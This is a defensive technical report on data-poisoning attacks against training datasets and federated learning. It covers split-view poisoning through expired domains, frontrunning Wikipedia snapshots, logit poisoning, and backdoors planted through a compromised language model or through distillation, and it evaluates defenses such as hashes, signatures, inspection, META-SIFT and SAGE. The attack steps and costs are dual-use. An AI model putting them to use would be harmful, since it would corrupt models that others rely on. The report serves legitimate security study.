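An attacker can poison a public dataset before its release by contributing bad examples or planting them where the curator will collect them. Everyone who downloads the dataset then gets the same poisoned examples. Checking the download against a published hash doesn't detect the poisoning, because the curator computes the hash from the poisoned file.

Curators' filters can miss such items. LAION, a non-profit that compiles lists of captioned web images, filtered its LAION-5B dataset for suspected child sexual abuse material before release, but later found that 2,236 links matched records of such material (LAION, 2024). LAION does not describe this as an attack, but deliberately planted items could pass the filters in the same way.

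Whoever runs a mirror or repackaged version of a trustworthy dataset can also swap files in it. *ScatSpotter* (2024), which introduces a collection of dog-waste photographs, warns that files at a stable web address can change silently, so users have to trust the host. The original publisher's hashes expose such a swap if the user gets them directly from the publisher. Copies can also preserve faults that the publisher has fixed. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and released a cleaned version eight months later, but it could only urge people who held the old version to delete or update it.

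Other datasets are only lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, and every user downloads the images or documents separately. The content at an address can change while the list stays the same.

### Split-view poisoning

Curators publish some image datasets as lists of web addresses and captions to avoid storage costs, privacy problems and copyright claims. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call an attack on such a list split-view poisoning. The curator may have found a harmless picture at an address, but a user who visits it months or years later may get a different one, because the list doesn't record what the original picture contained.

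Anyone can buy a domain name once its owner lets the registration expire, so the attacker does not have to break into anything.

1. The attacker takes the published list and looks up which domains have expired.
2. The attacker buys the domains that offer the most listed images per dollar, or those whose images have useful captions.
3. The attacker puts new images at the listed addresses and waits. Every later download includes them, so the attacker doesn't need to know when it will happen.

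The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses, but can still choose an image's label by buying an address that already has a suitable caption. For example, to get a picture of a cat into a dataset as a "donut", the attacker buys an address whose caption mentions donuts and puts the picture there.

The owner of a domain can also send different content to different visitors. Carlini and colleagues found that 77% of the requests they received carried the same browser identifier, which is built into img2dataset, a popular download tool. An attacker could send a poisoned image in response to requests with that identifier and a harmless one to everyone else. An employee who checked the links by clicking on them would see nothing wrong.

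### How much an attacker could buy

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if every lookup of it failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it at an ordinary price. The table shows eight of the ten datasets, and the buyable shares are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
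|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Already had them |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Already had them |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | None |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | Added after the study |
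| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | None (perceptual only) |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | Added after the study |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy lapsed domains hosting at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older lists are usually more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are also at risk. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

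To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains, including some from each domain, and at least half of its requests were for listed images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

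The researchers took care not to harm anyone. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so users lost nothing, since the expired domains would not have served the images either. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no former owner asked for a domain back.

The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target classes, they took 1,000 captions that mentioned the class and replaced their images with a single unrelated image, then trained an image-and-text model on the result. The model assigned the unrelated image to the target class for 60% of the classes, although each set of 1,000 was only 0.00025% of the data. This was ordinary training on a huge dataset, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a server that scores client updates. But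 the test shows that an attack can work when the attacker has no control over the captions.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different images, and found only one, which a speculator was using to show advertisements. The conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks.

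### Frontrunning a scheduled snapshot

Some sources, mainly Wikipedia, publish the content itself as periodic snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker edits a page just before the snapshot reaches it, so the snapshot permanently keeps the edit even if editors undo it minutes later.

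The attack depends on predicting when the snapshot will reach each page. Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each processing its articles in numerical order at a steady speed. The researchers could usually predict an article's turn to within about 30 minutes by using the previous snapshot and the public edit history. They allowed another 30 minutes for uncertainty about the true times. About 32% of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit.

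They then estimated how many malicious edits would end up in a snapshot. An edit counted as a success only if it came before the earliest possible snapshot time for that article and was likely to survive until the latest possible one. With the best timing, 6.5% of edits to English Wikipedia would succeed. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the snapshot time of each article easier to predict.

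The 6.5% is an estimate from past edits, since the researchers changed nothing on Wikipedia. An attacker couldn't realistically poison that share of all articles, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive IP addresses. But an attacker who wants only ten poisoned articles would need about 150 attempts at that success rate, and could try again at the next snapshot.

The researchers proposed taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. A provider that needs only 1,000 articles can protect itself by checking each one's edit history and dropping any article if editors reverted its text soon after the snapshot.

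### What has changed since

Six of the affected datasets now come with hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to img2dataset that rejects any image whose hash doesn't match. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, the lists for the cleaned version of LAION-5B include a hash next to each address. LAION says it uses the hashes to accept only images it has already checked.

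Hash checks leave gaps in this protection. LAION computed its hashes in March 2023, but LAION-5B draws on web data collected up to September 2022. If an image changed in between, the hash matches the changed version. The check is optional for LAION-400M, and users can ignore hashes that a dataset provides. For FaceScrub and PubFig, only one of each dataset's six most popular download scripts could verify hashes. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the attack became public, had no hashes.

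Many users avoid strict hash checking because it rejects too much. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing or a new file format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

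This loss matters much less for a small trusted dataset. A provider that needs 1,000 images can discard every mismatch and still have 1.1 million to choose from. But the unchanged images may not be typical of the rest, so the provider should check that they still cover the classes it needs.

No later study appears to have repeated the count of expired domains, but several from 2026 show how quickly lists of web addresses decay. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages, reports a test in which only 23% of the listed PDFs were still available as exactly the same file. These were 56% of the PDFs that could be downloaded, which implies that about 41% of the addresses still worked. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1% of attempted downloads succeeded for DataComp, a large list of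 captioned images.

Dead links also increase an attacker's share of the downloaded files. Honest sites go offline over time, while an attacker keeps paying for its domains. If 41% of the links still work and the attacker controls 0.1% of the list, about 0.24% of the downloaded files are the attacker's. *Theia* (2026) describes a download system for Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster photographs that still comes as a list of addresses. When a link fails, the system takes another from the list until it has 100,000 complete images. It checks that each file arrived intact, but this would not reveal that someone had replaced the picture.

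The simplest protection for a small dataset is to download the files once, check those copies and keep them. If employees review images online and the server downloads them again later, the images could change in between. Keeping copies also protects against files disappearing from the web, a problem noted in *UMAMI* (2026). Its food-image dataset gives addresses and hashes for most of the pictures it can't redistribute, but a hash can only verify a file that is still available, not recover one that has been removed.

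### Drawing a small dataset from a large source

A large source can contain a few poisoned items without any of them reaching the trusted dataset. If an attacker controls a share s of the source and the provider draws n items at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned item is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share controlled | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
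| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 0.01% of a source is poisoned, the share that $60 could buy, nine out of ten random samples of 1,000 items would contain no poison. A provider that draws a new sample of that size every month would still have about a 70% chance of including at least one poisoned item within a year. For $1,000, an attacker could buy 0.61% of FaceScrub, and a random sample of 1,000 images would then contain about six poisoned ones on average.

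One poisoned item in 1,000 is a corruption rate of 0.1%, below most of the thresholds calculated earlier, though a single planted example can decide a close comparison between two models. An attacker who relies on random draws also can't tell whether any of the poison got into the server's dataset, so they can't be sure that malicious clients trained to match the poison will score well.

### How filtering by topic can help an attacker

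Few providers would draw at random from a list of 400 million images. They would search the captions for the classes their model has to recognize, and an attacker can buy domains with the same search in mind. Let m be the share of the attacker's items that match the search and t the share of all items that match it. The attacker's share of the results is then

s · m / t

Suppose the attacker controls 40,000 images in a list of 400 million, or 0.01%, and all of their captions mention donuts. If 1% of all captions in the list mention donuts, the search returns four million images and the attacker controls 1% of them. A sample of 1,000 of these results would contain ten poisoned images on average, compared with 0.1 in a sample of the whole list. For a rarer topic, with only 400,000 matching captions, the average would be 100.

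The filter makes no difference if the attacker bought domains without regard to topic, because m then equals t, and it removes all the poison if the attacker chose domains for the wrong topic. But the topic is often easy to guess, since anyone can see what a photo app or a medical service is meant to recognize. The domains can also be affordable. In their test on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues found at least 1,000 suitable captions for each of ten classes on domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

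In a balanced dataset, the damage stays within the targeted class. If the provider takes 100 images for each of ten classes and the attacker controls 1% of the donut results, the dataset will contain one poisoned image on average.

A limit of one image per domain makes the attack more expensive, because attackers save money by buying domains that host many listed images. Suppose the attacker's 40,000 donut pictures are on 100 domains, and 56,000 domains in the list have donut pictures. If the provider picks domains at random and takes one picture from each, the attacker's share falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The limit works less well when many honest pictures come from a few large hosting sites, because it excludes most of those too.

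### Public data in federated distillation

Some federated systems use public data for a different purpose. In federated distillation, clients share their models' predictions instead of parameter changes, so each client can use a different kind of model. Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, describe a round as follows:

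1. Each client trains its own model on its private data.
2. The server selects examples from a public dataset that all clients hold. Each client runs its model on them and sends back the predictions, usually as one raw score per class.
3. The server combines the predictions, for instance by averaging, and returns the result.
4. Each client trains its model to match the combined predictions on those examples.

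In this setting, every client learns from the public dataset, even if the server doesn't use it to judge them, so poison in it can reach all of their models. Whoever selects the examples can also affect clients' privacy. Shi and colleagues show that a server can use a client's predictions to infer how common each class is in that client's private data.

An attacker can poison either the predictions or the public dataset. Most published attacks poison the predictions, which requires control of some clients but no access to the dataset. In *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (Yu, Zhu and Hu, 2024), malicious clients shuffle the scores for each public example and then enlarge them. In *Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), they move the top score to the bottom and shift all the others up one place,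 so the second most likely class looks like the answer. With 30% of clients malicious, this second attack reduced average accuracy on small color photographs from 52.5% to 39.6%. Random scores reduced it almost as much, to 40.7%. In the systems that Tang and colleagues attacked, clients shared predictions on their own private examples, so there was no public dataset to poison.

The server can counter these attacks by looking for clients whose predictions differ from the rest, as Yu and colleagues do. That approach fails if the dataset itself is poisoned, because honest clients may all make the same wrong prediction.

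In *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Li, Wu and Wang (2023) tested a poisoned public dataset in a system where every client is honest. The server creates the dataset with generative models, and the attacker has compromised the language model that controls the process. Some of the 10,000 synthetic examples therefore carry a trigger and the attacker's label. Clients train on this labeled dataset, then on their private data, and then exchange predictions on the synthetic dataset for 50 rounds.

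In one test, private data was spread unevenly over 50 clients, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples in every class except the target class. The backdoor succeeded on 83.8% of triggered photographs, compared with 7.5% without an attack, and ordinary accuracy fell from 48.2% to 43.0%. A conventional attack through one malicious client had no effect in the same setting. In a separate test with five clients and evenly spread data, poisoning 5% of the same classes, or about 450 of 10,000 images, was enough for the backdoor to succeed about 75% of the time.

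The results for text were less consistent. On news headlines with five clients and uneven data, the backdoor succeeded only 19.8% of the time, while the attack through a malicious client succeeded 41.9% of the time.

This experiment does not show how much of the damage came from distillation. The clients had trained on the wrong labels before they exchanged any predictions, which is enough to plant a backdoor without any federated learning. When Li and colleagues used only a fifth of the public dataset in each exchange, the success rate fell by no more than 12%, so the initial training probably caused much of the damage. A system in which clients never train on the public labels might be considerably safer.

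A server that trains its model by distillation would not necessarily be immune to poisoned data, even if the teacher models were clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary distillation, in which one student model learns from the predictions of a single clean teacher. They altered pictures of deer slightly until the teacher classified them as frogs, added a white square, and kept only the pictures that the teacher still classified as frogs. The student learned to associate the square with frogs, although the teacher had no backdoor. The attack still worked when they poisoned 10% of the images in the source class, which is about 1% of a balanced ten-class dataset.

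In federated distillation, the clients' combined predictions act as the teacher. Honest clients could therefore teach one another a backdoor from images that fool most of their models. A malicious client would receive the combined predictions every round and could use them to see which images work. Fooling many different models is probably harder than fooling one known teacher, and this version of the attack appears to be untested.

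## Checking a trusted dataset before use: provenance and inspection

A provider can check a trusted dataset by recording where each example came from, freezing a copy, verifying hashes and signatures, inspecting the examples, running automated tests and restricting later changes. Most of these steps show only that nobody has altered the data since a certain moment. Only inspection and automated tests address whether the data was clean at that moment, and neither is fully reliable.

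The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends versions of all seven. The agency wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement that May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. The advice covers AI data in general, so a provider has to adapt it to a federated server.

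### Recording the source

For each example, the provider should record who supplied it, when, and from which account or web address, as well as who labeled it and what anyone changed afterwards. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger. People can add entries to it but can't edit or delete old ones, so no single person can rewrite the dataset's history unnoticed.

A record of where each example came from helps the provider find and remove suspect examples when it discovers a problem, though it doesn't prove that any example is clean. Suppose a root dataset of 1,000 pictures includes five from a volunteer account that turns out to be fake. The provider can remove those five and look for others that arrived from the same device. Without the record, it would have to inspect or replace the whole dataset. The provider can also use the record to calculate how much of each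 class one contributor supplied.

Contributors can lie about where a picture came from. Content credentials make this harder by recording a media file's origin and edits in signed metadata attached to the file. The agencies caution that this metadata alone can't establish whether the content is true. For example, a staged scene photographed with a genuine camera could still have valid credentials.

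The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from dataset suppliers. The certificate would state that the data contains no known compromised material, so it would not cover undiscovered poison.

### Freezing a copy

The provider should store the files exactly as they arrived and use that copy for every later step. This prevents split-view changes after the download but does not remove poison already in the files.

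Most images need resizing or cropping before a model can use them. The NSA and its partners recommend storing each permanently changed version as a new entry, with a note of the change. If the provider also keeps the original image, it can run better tests on that image when they become available.

A permanent copy can conflict with a volunteer's wish to withdraw. The agencies accept that an append-only database may sometimes need deletions, though they mention only old material that is no longer relevant. A provider could delete a withdrawn picture and keep its hash and the deletion date in the ledger.

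### Verifying hashes

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with that hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the file has not changed since someone computed the original hash, but the file could already have been poisoned by then.

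A manifest is a list of all the files in a dataset with their hashes. It should also cover the labels, since an insider could otherwise relabel every picture without changing any image hash. LAION-5B, by contrast, at first had hashes for its web addresses and captions but not for its images. A single hash of a complete manifest is enough to detect any added, missing or altered example.

The agencies recommend that curators attach a hash to every item, and that users check the hashes during download and discard any item that doesn't match. A mismatch is a good reason to leave an image out, but it is weak evidence of an attack because many mismatches will be false alarms. If a website resizes a photograph, saves it again at a different quality or strips out its location data, the hash changes completely even though the picture looks the same. In Conceptual Captions 3M, 1.8 million images no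 longer matched their hashes. If an attacker had replaced 0.01% of the dataset, those replacements would have accounted for fewer than one in 5,000 of the mismatches.

Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file avoids false alarms from changed metadata, but not from resizing or lossy compression. These false alarms mostly stop once the provider freezes and hashes its own copy. Nobody should re-encode those files, so a mismatch there warrants investigation.

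### Verifying signatures

Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature addresses this. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly this manifest, but not that the signer was honest or careful. The check gives no protection if an attacker has stolen the private key or tricked the provider into accepting the wrong public key. The agencies encourage organizations to use trusted certificate authorities, which confirm who owns a key.

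They also recommend that providers sign the original data and that anyone who later revises it sign the revision. An insider who relabels ten examples must then either sign the change or leave it unsigned, which the next check would detect. This may deter an employee who expects someone to review the changes, but it does little against fake volunteers, who can sign their own uploads.

### Inspecting the examples

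A root dataset is usually small enough for people to inspect in full. At ten seconds per picture, one person could inspect 1,000 in under three hours.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much poison people find by inspecting a dataset. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 small color photographs and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three data-labeling companies and assigned a different three to each dataset. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

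| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images missed | Corruption rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Labels and images | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Images only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

The last column is calculated from the reported figures, assuming that the provider discards every flagged image and that annotators wrongly flag 9.1% of clean images (the study's average) under every attack.

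The annotators found most of the poisoned images that had wrong labels. They did about equally well whether or not the attacker had also altered the image, which suggests that they usually detected the poison by its label. When only the image had changed, they did little better than flagging 10% of images at random, which would miss 90% of the poison. The NSA and its partners also warn that subtle edits, such as hidden watermarks, can look valid to human reviewers.

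Inspection cuts wrong-label poison roughly tenfold, but this may not be enough. In the tests of corrupted base sets, some centralized defenses failed at a corruption rate of 1%, about the level that remained here after inspection. Inspection is more useful when there is little poison to begin with. If 1% of the labels are wrong, one inspection should leave about 0.1% wrong. A second inspector would reduce this further, but probably by less than another factor of ten, because both people may misjudge the same difficult images.

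A provider can usually discard every flagged image, since this removes only about 9% of the clean ones. But the wrongly flagged images are probably ambiguous or unusual, so removing them could make the dataset less representative of the clients' data.

Real inspections may work better or worse than the study suggests. Its images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of higher resolution to future work. One in ten of the study's images was poisoned, and employees who see hundreds of clean images for each poisoned one may pay less attention.

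An attacker can alter a picture of a cat in the root dataset so slightly that a person still sees a cat, while the model represents it as a dog. The label "cat" then contradicts the model's prediction, so the picture should affect the reference update much as a dog mislabeled "cat" would. Other small changes to correctly labeled images may do little harm, because a well-trained model already predicts the right label and the gradients are small. The attacker has to predict how the model will represent the picture later in training, but malicious clients receive a copy of the model whenever they take part. The human study did not measure how such images would affect a federated server.

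### Running automated tests

Many automated tests give each example an outlier score, and the provider can keep the examples with the lowest scores. Zeng and colleagues tested five methods of this kind:

- Pixel distance measures how far an image is from the average image of its class.
- Model-based distance replaces that average with a typical image reconstructed from a trained model.
- Spectral filtering looks for images whose internal features stand out along the direction in which features vary most.
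- Early loss treats a low loss at the start of training as suspicious, because models often learn backdoored examples quickly.
- Self-influence estimates how strongly an image affects the training loss.

Each method chose 100 images per class from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. The table shows what percentage of the images chosen from the attacked class were clean.

| Attack | Random choice | Pixel distance | Model-based distance | Spectral filtering | Early loss | Self-influence |
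|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labeled as dogs | 83.3 | 92 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Narcissus (hidden trigger, correct labels) | 90 | 90 | 0 | 94.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
| Poison Frogs (altered images, correct labels) | 90 | 90 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| BadNets (trigger and wrong labels) | 66.7 | 63 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 70.3 |

Half of the 20 results were worse than random choice, and no method beat random choice against all four attacks. Under the Narcissus attack, all 100 images that the model-based method chose from the attacked class were poisoned. Narcissus searches for a pattern that a model associates very strongly with the attacked class, which probably made the poisoned images look like ideal examples of that class.

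The early-loss method has a similar weakness against wrong labels. It keeps images with a high loss, which mislabeled images usually have. In a further test where 20% of all labels were wrong at random, about 90% of the images it chose were mislabeled.

The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection before training, but they call filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and say they can't yet prescribe precise methods. Zeng and colleagues' results show that a poorly chosen test can increase the proportion of poisoned data instead of reducing it. When a provider calls its root dataset "vetted", as Xiao and colleagues do, an auditor should therefore ask which tests it used and against which attacks.

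### How META-SIFT chooses clean examples

Zeng and colleagues propose META-SIFT, which relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data predicts poisoned examples badly. The method therefore searches for a split of the data in which training on one part gives the highest possible loss on the other. It does not look for traces of a particular attack.

Suppose ten pictures in a larger dataset have the label "cat", but two of them show dogs. A model trained on the eight real cats might give the label "cat" a probability of 5% for each dog, which is a loss of 3.0 per picture. A model trained on both dogs and six of the cats might give that label a probability of 80% for each of the two remaining cats, which is a loss of 0.22 per picture. The search would select the first split, which has the higher loss and leaves the dogs out of training.

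Write B for the training part, zᵢ for an example, L for the loss and θ for the model's parameters. The problem is then

maximize over B: Σ L(θ\*(B), zᵢ), summed over the examples outside B

where θ\*(B) is the set of parameters that minimizes the total loss on the examples inside B. B must contain equally many examples of every class and at least half of the data, since the method assumes that poison is in the minority.

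Trying every split is impossible, as there are about 10³⁰ ways to divide even 100 examples in two. META-SIFT therefore gives each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves a continuous version:

maximize over v: Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ\*(v), zᵢ)

where θ\*(v) minimizes Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ). An example with a weight near 1 counts mostly towards training, and one with a weight near 0 mostly towards testing. A small neural network calculates each weight from the example's loss, so the search adjusts that network instead of tens of thousands of separate weights.

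The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Go through the data again in batches. For each batch, take a trial training step, adjust the weight network to increase the loss on the low-weight examples, then take the real training step with the new weights.
3. Repeat the first two steps from different random starts to produce several pairs of model and weight network.
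4. Make a randomly altered copy of the dataset for each pair by cropping, rotating, flipping and blurring the images, and calculate the weights on that copy.
5. Average each example's weights over all the pairs and keep the examples with the highest averages in each class.

Steps 3 to 5 matter because a single run is noisy, and because predictions for clean images usually survive small alterations. In one test with a BadNets attack, five pairs could select 5,170 images without including any poison, while one pair could select only 1,550. Without the alterations, the limit was 280. Five runs took about 100 seconds each on CIFAR-10.

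### What the 100% precision depends on

In the main tests, META-SIFT chose 1,000 images from each poisoned dataset, and none of the chosen images were poisoned (100% precision). The tests covered up to 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and three subsets of the ImageNet photo collection.

The result depends on clean examples being the majority in each class. META-SIFT chose only clean images when 40% of the examples in the attacked classes were poisoned. At 50%, roughly 12% to 32% of the images it chose from those classes were poisoned, depending on the attack. A provider that collects data from volunteers can't assume a clean majority, because half of the volunteers may be malicious.

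The provider also needs far more data than it intends to keep. The 1,000 chosen images made up between 2% and 8% of each source dataset, and Zeng and colleagues say the method can reliably pick out about 5% of a dataset. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 volunteered pictures could expect about 50 clean ones, and the method might work less well on such a small source.

The selected images worked well in centralized defenses. I-BAU, one of the backdoor removers discussed earlier, left a backdoor working on 96.6% of triggered traffic signs when its base set was a random sample of the poisoned data. With images chosen by META-SIFT, this fell to 10.7%, slightly below the 12.6% for randomly chosen clean images. Zeng and colleagues think the method favors especially consistent images.

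This preference could be a drawback in a root dataset. If the chosen images are easy, the shared model will fit them sooner and their gradients will shrink faster. A lower rate of undetected corruption would then be enough to reverse the ranking of honest and malicious clients. Easy images might also lower the trust scores of honest clients with unusual data.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They altered poisoned images until a clean model predicted their labels with almost no loss, but META-SIFT still chose only clean images. They then altered the poison so that five trained pairs of models would give it high weights. Those pairs chose only poisoned images for the attacked class, but new pairs trained on the altered dataset chose no poisoned images. The alterations also weakened some of the attacks. Narcissus's success rate fell from 100% to less than 10%, so excluding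 its images is weak evidence for META-SIFT. BadNets is a better test because it still succeeded about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether someone could design a stronger attack against META-SIFT.

Han and colleagues later tested META-SIFT on a different task. They discarded the 1,000 images with the lowest weights from a dataset of 50,000, instead of keeping the 1,000 with the highest. On average, this removed between 24 and 105 of the 500 poisoned images, depending on the attack, compared with about ten if images were discarded at random. This doesn't contradict the reported precision, because the highest-ranked images can all be clean while most of the poison is in the middle of the ranking. A provider can use META-SIFT to pick a small subset, but shouldn't expect it to clean a dataset by removing only a few images.

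### Using confirmed poison to find more

The tests described so far need no confirmed examples of poison. SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, uses a few, which a provider might have from investigating an earlier incident. By default, it needs only 22 verified CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

A neural network trained on a separate photo collection turns each image into a vector, placing similar images close together. For each unverified image i, SAGE then estimates the probability of poison as

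pᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · simᵢⱼ)

The sums run over the verified images. simᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and τ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate. The provider discards image i if pᵢ is at least 0.5.

Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones by ten to one, SAGE removes an image only if it resembles the poisoned examples much more closely than the clean ones. If the image is equally similar to all the clean examples and equally similar to both poisoned ones, its similarity to the poisoned examples must be higher by at least ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report a τ of about 13 in one test of their settings and 3.5 in another, so the required difference would be 0.18 or 0.65.

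The tests of SAGE used poisoned images with correct labels and small changes that people usually miss. Three of the attacks try to make the model misclassify one chosen image. With 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 on average in every setting and removed no more than 2% of the dataset. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defense. A random sample of 1,000 images from the cleaned dataset would contain at most about 0.4 poisoned ones on average, compared with ten before cleaning.

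SAGE worked less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it found about half of the 250 poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of four backdoor attacks from 89.7–93.8% to 13.1–46.2%.

The confirmed poisoned images in these tests came from the same attack as the ones SAGE had to find. A provider that has never caught an attack has no such examples, and one that has may face a different attack next time. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if someone wrongly verifies a poisoned image as clean, or if an attacker makes the poisoned images differ from one another, which would undermine the method's central assumption.

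### Restricting later changes

Once the dataset passes these checks, the provider should make it read-only and require a second person to approve any change. The provider should also store the manifest's hash where the dataset's administrators can't edit it, or an insider could change both the data and the hash.

The NSA and its partners recommend verifying the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the operator should stop training and audit the whole database. In federated learning, the server rereads its trusted dataset every round, so it makes sense to check the manifest each time. Hashing 1,000 small images takes a fraction of a second.

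These restrictions don't remove poison that the provider has already accepted, and they can fail if two insiders work together. They also don't cover the software that loads the data unless the manifest includes it. Someone could mislabel the whole dataset without touching its files by editing the script that matches label numbers to class names. New examples should go through the same checks as the original ones, because an attacker could otherwise wait for an update and poison that.

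### Matching the checks to the routes

Hashes, signatures and restrictions protect a dataset that was clean at some point. If fake volunteers supplied the data, or someone poisoned the dataset before its release, there may never have been a clean version to compare with. The provider then depends mainly on inspection and automated tests, which are the least certain checks.

| Check | Sybil volunteers | Insiders | Poisoned releases | Altered copies | Split-view changes |
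|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Helps remove the examples of accounts caught later | Shows who made a change, unless the insider controls the record | Helps find affected examples after a warning | Shows which host supplied the copy | Shows the address and download date |
| Frozen copy | No protection | Keeps an original for comparison | No protection | Prevents swaps after download | Prevents changes after download |
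| Hashes | No protection | Detect later changes if the insider can't replace the hashes | No protection | Detect changes if the hashes come from the publisher | Detect changes made after the curator computed the hashes |
| Signatures | No protection | Expose unsigned changes and link signed ones to a person | No protection | Detect changes if the public key is genuine | Protect the curator's list of hashes |
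| Human inspection | Finds most wrong labels but few subtle changes | Same, unless the insider is the inspector | Finds most wrong labels but few subtle changes | Finds most wrong labels but few subtle changes | Finds most mismatched pictures but few subtle changes |
| Automated tests | Unreliable if malicious examples are the majority in a class | May find poison unless the insider controls the test | May find poison, depending on the attack | May find poison, depending on the attack | May find poison, depending on the attack |
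| Restricted changes | No protection | Stop one person from changing the data alone | No protection | Protect the copy after download | Protect the copy after download |

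## Using several independent sources, and watching for disagreement during training

Inspection and automated tests can miss poison, so a provider may want a system that still works when part of its trusted data is bad. The provider can collect data from several sources, such as employees, a labeling company and a public dataset, and keep each source's data separate. The server then evaluates every client update once with each source's data and combines the results. If the results differ between sources, the provider also gets a warning that it couldn't get from one pooled dataset.

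### Keeping the sources apart

In FLTrust, the server would train a copy of the current model on each source to get one reference update per source. Each client then has one trust score per source, and the server uses the median. It can also rescale client updates to the median length of the reference updates. In defenses that use validation data, the server would compare models on each source separately and take a majority vote. Voting is safer than averaging the losses because a single planted example can have a very large loss.

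Suppose a provider has three sources of 100 examples each, and an attacker has planted 15 examples. The table uses the simplified model from the section on trust scores. It assumes that training is at a late stage (a = 0.01, b = 1) and that the poison is at right angles to the honest direction.

| How the server uses the data | Where the planted examples are | Honest score | Malicious score |
|---|---|---|---|
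| One pooled dataset | Anywhere | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Median of three sources | All in one source | 1 | 0 |
| Median of three sources | Five in each source | 0.19 | 0.98 |

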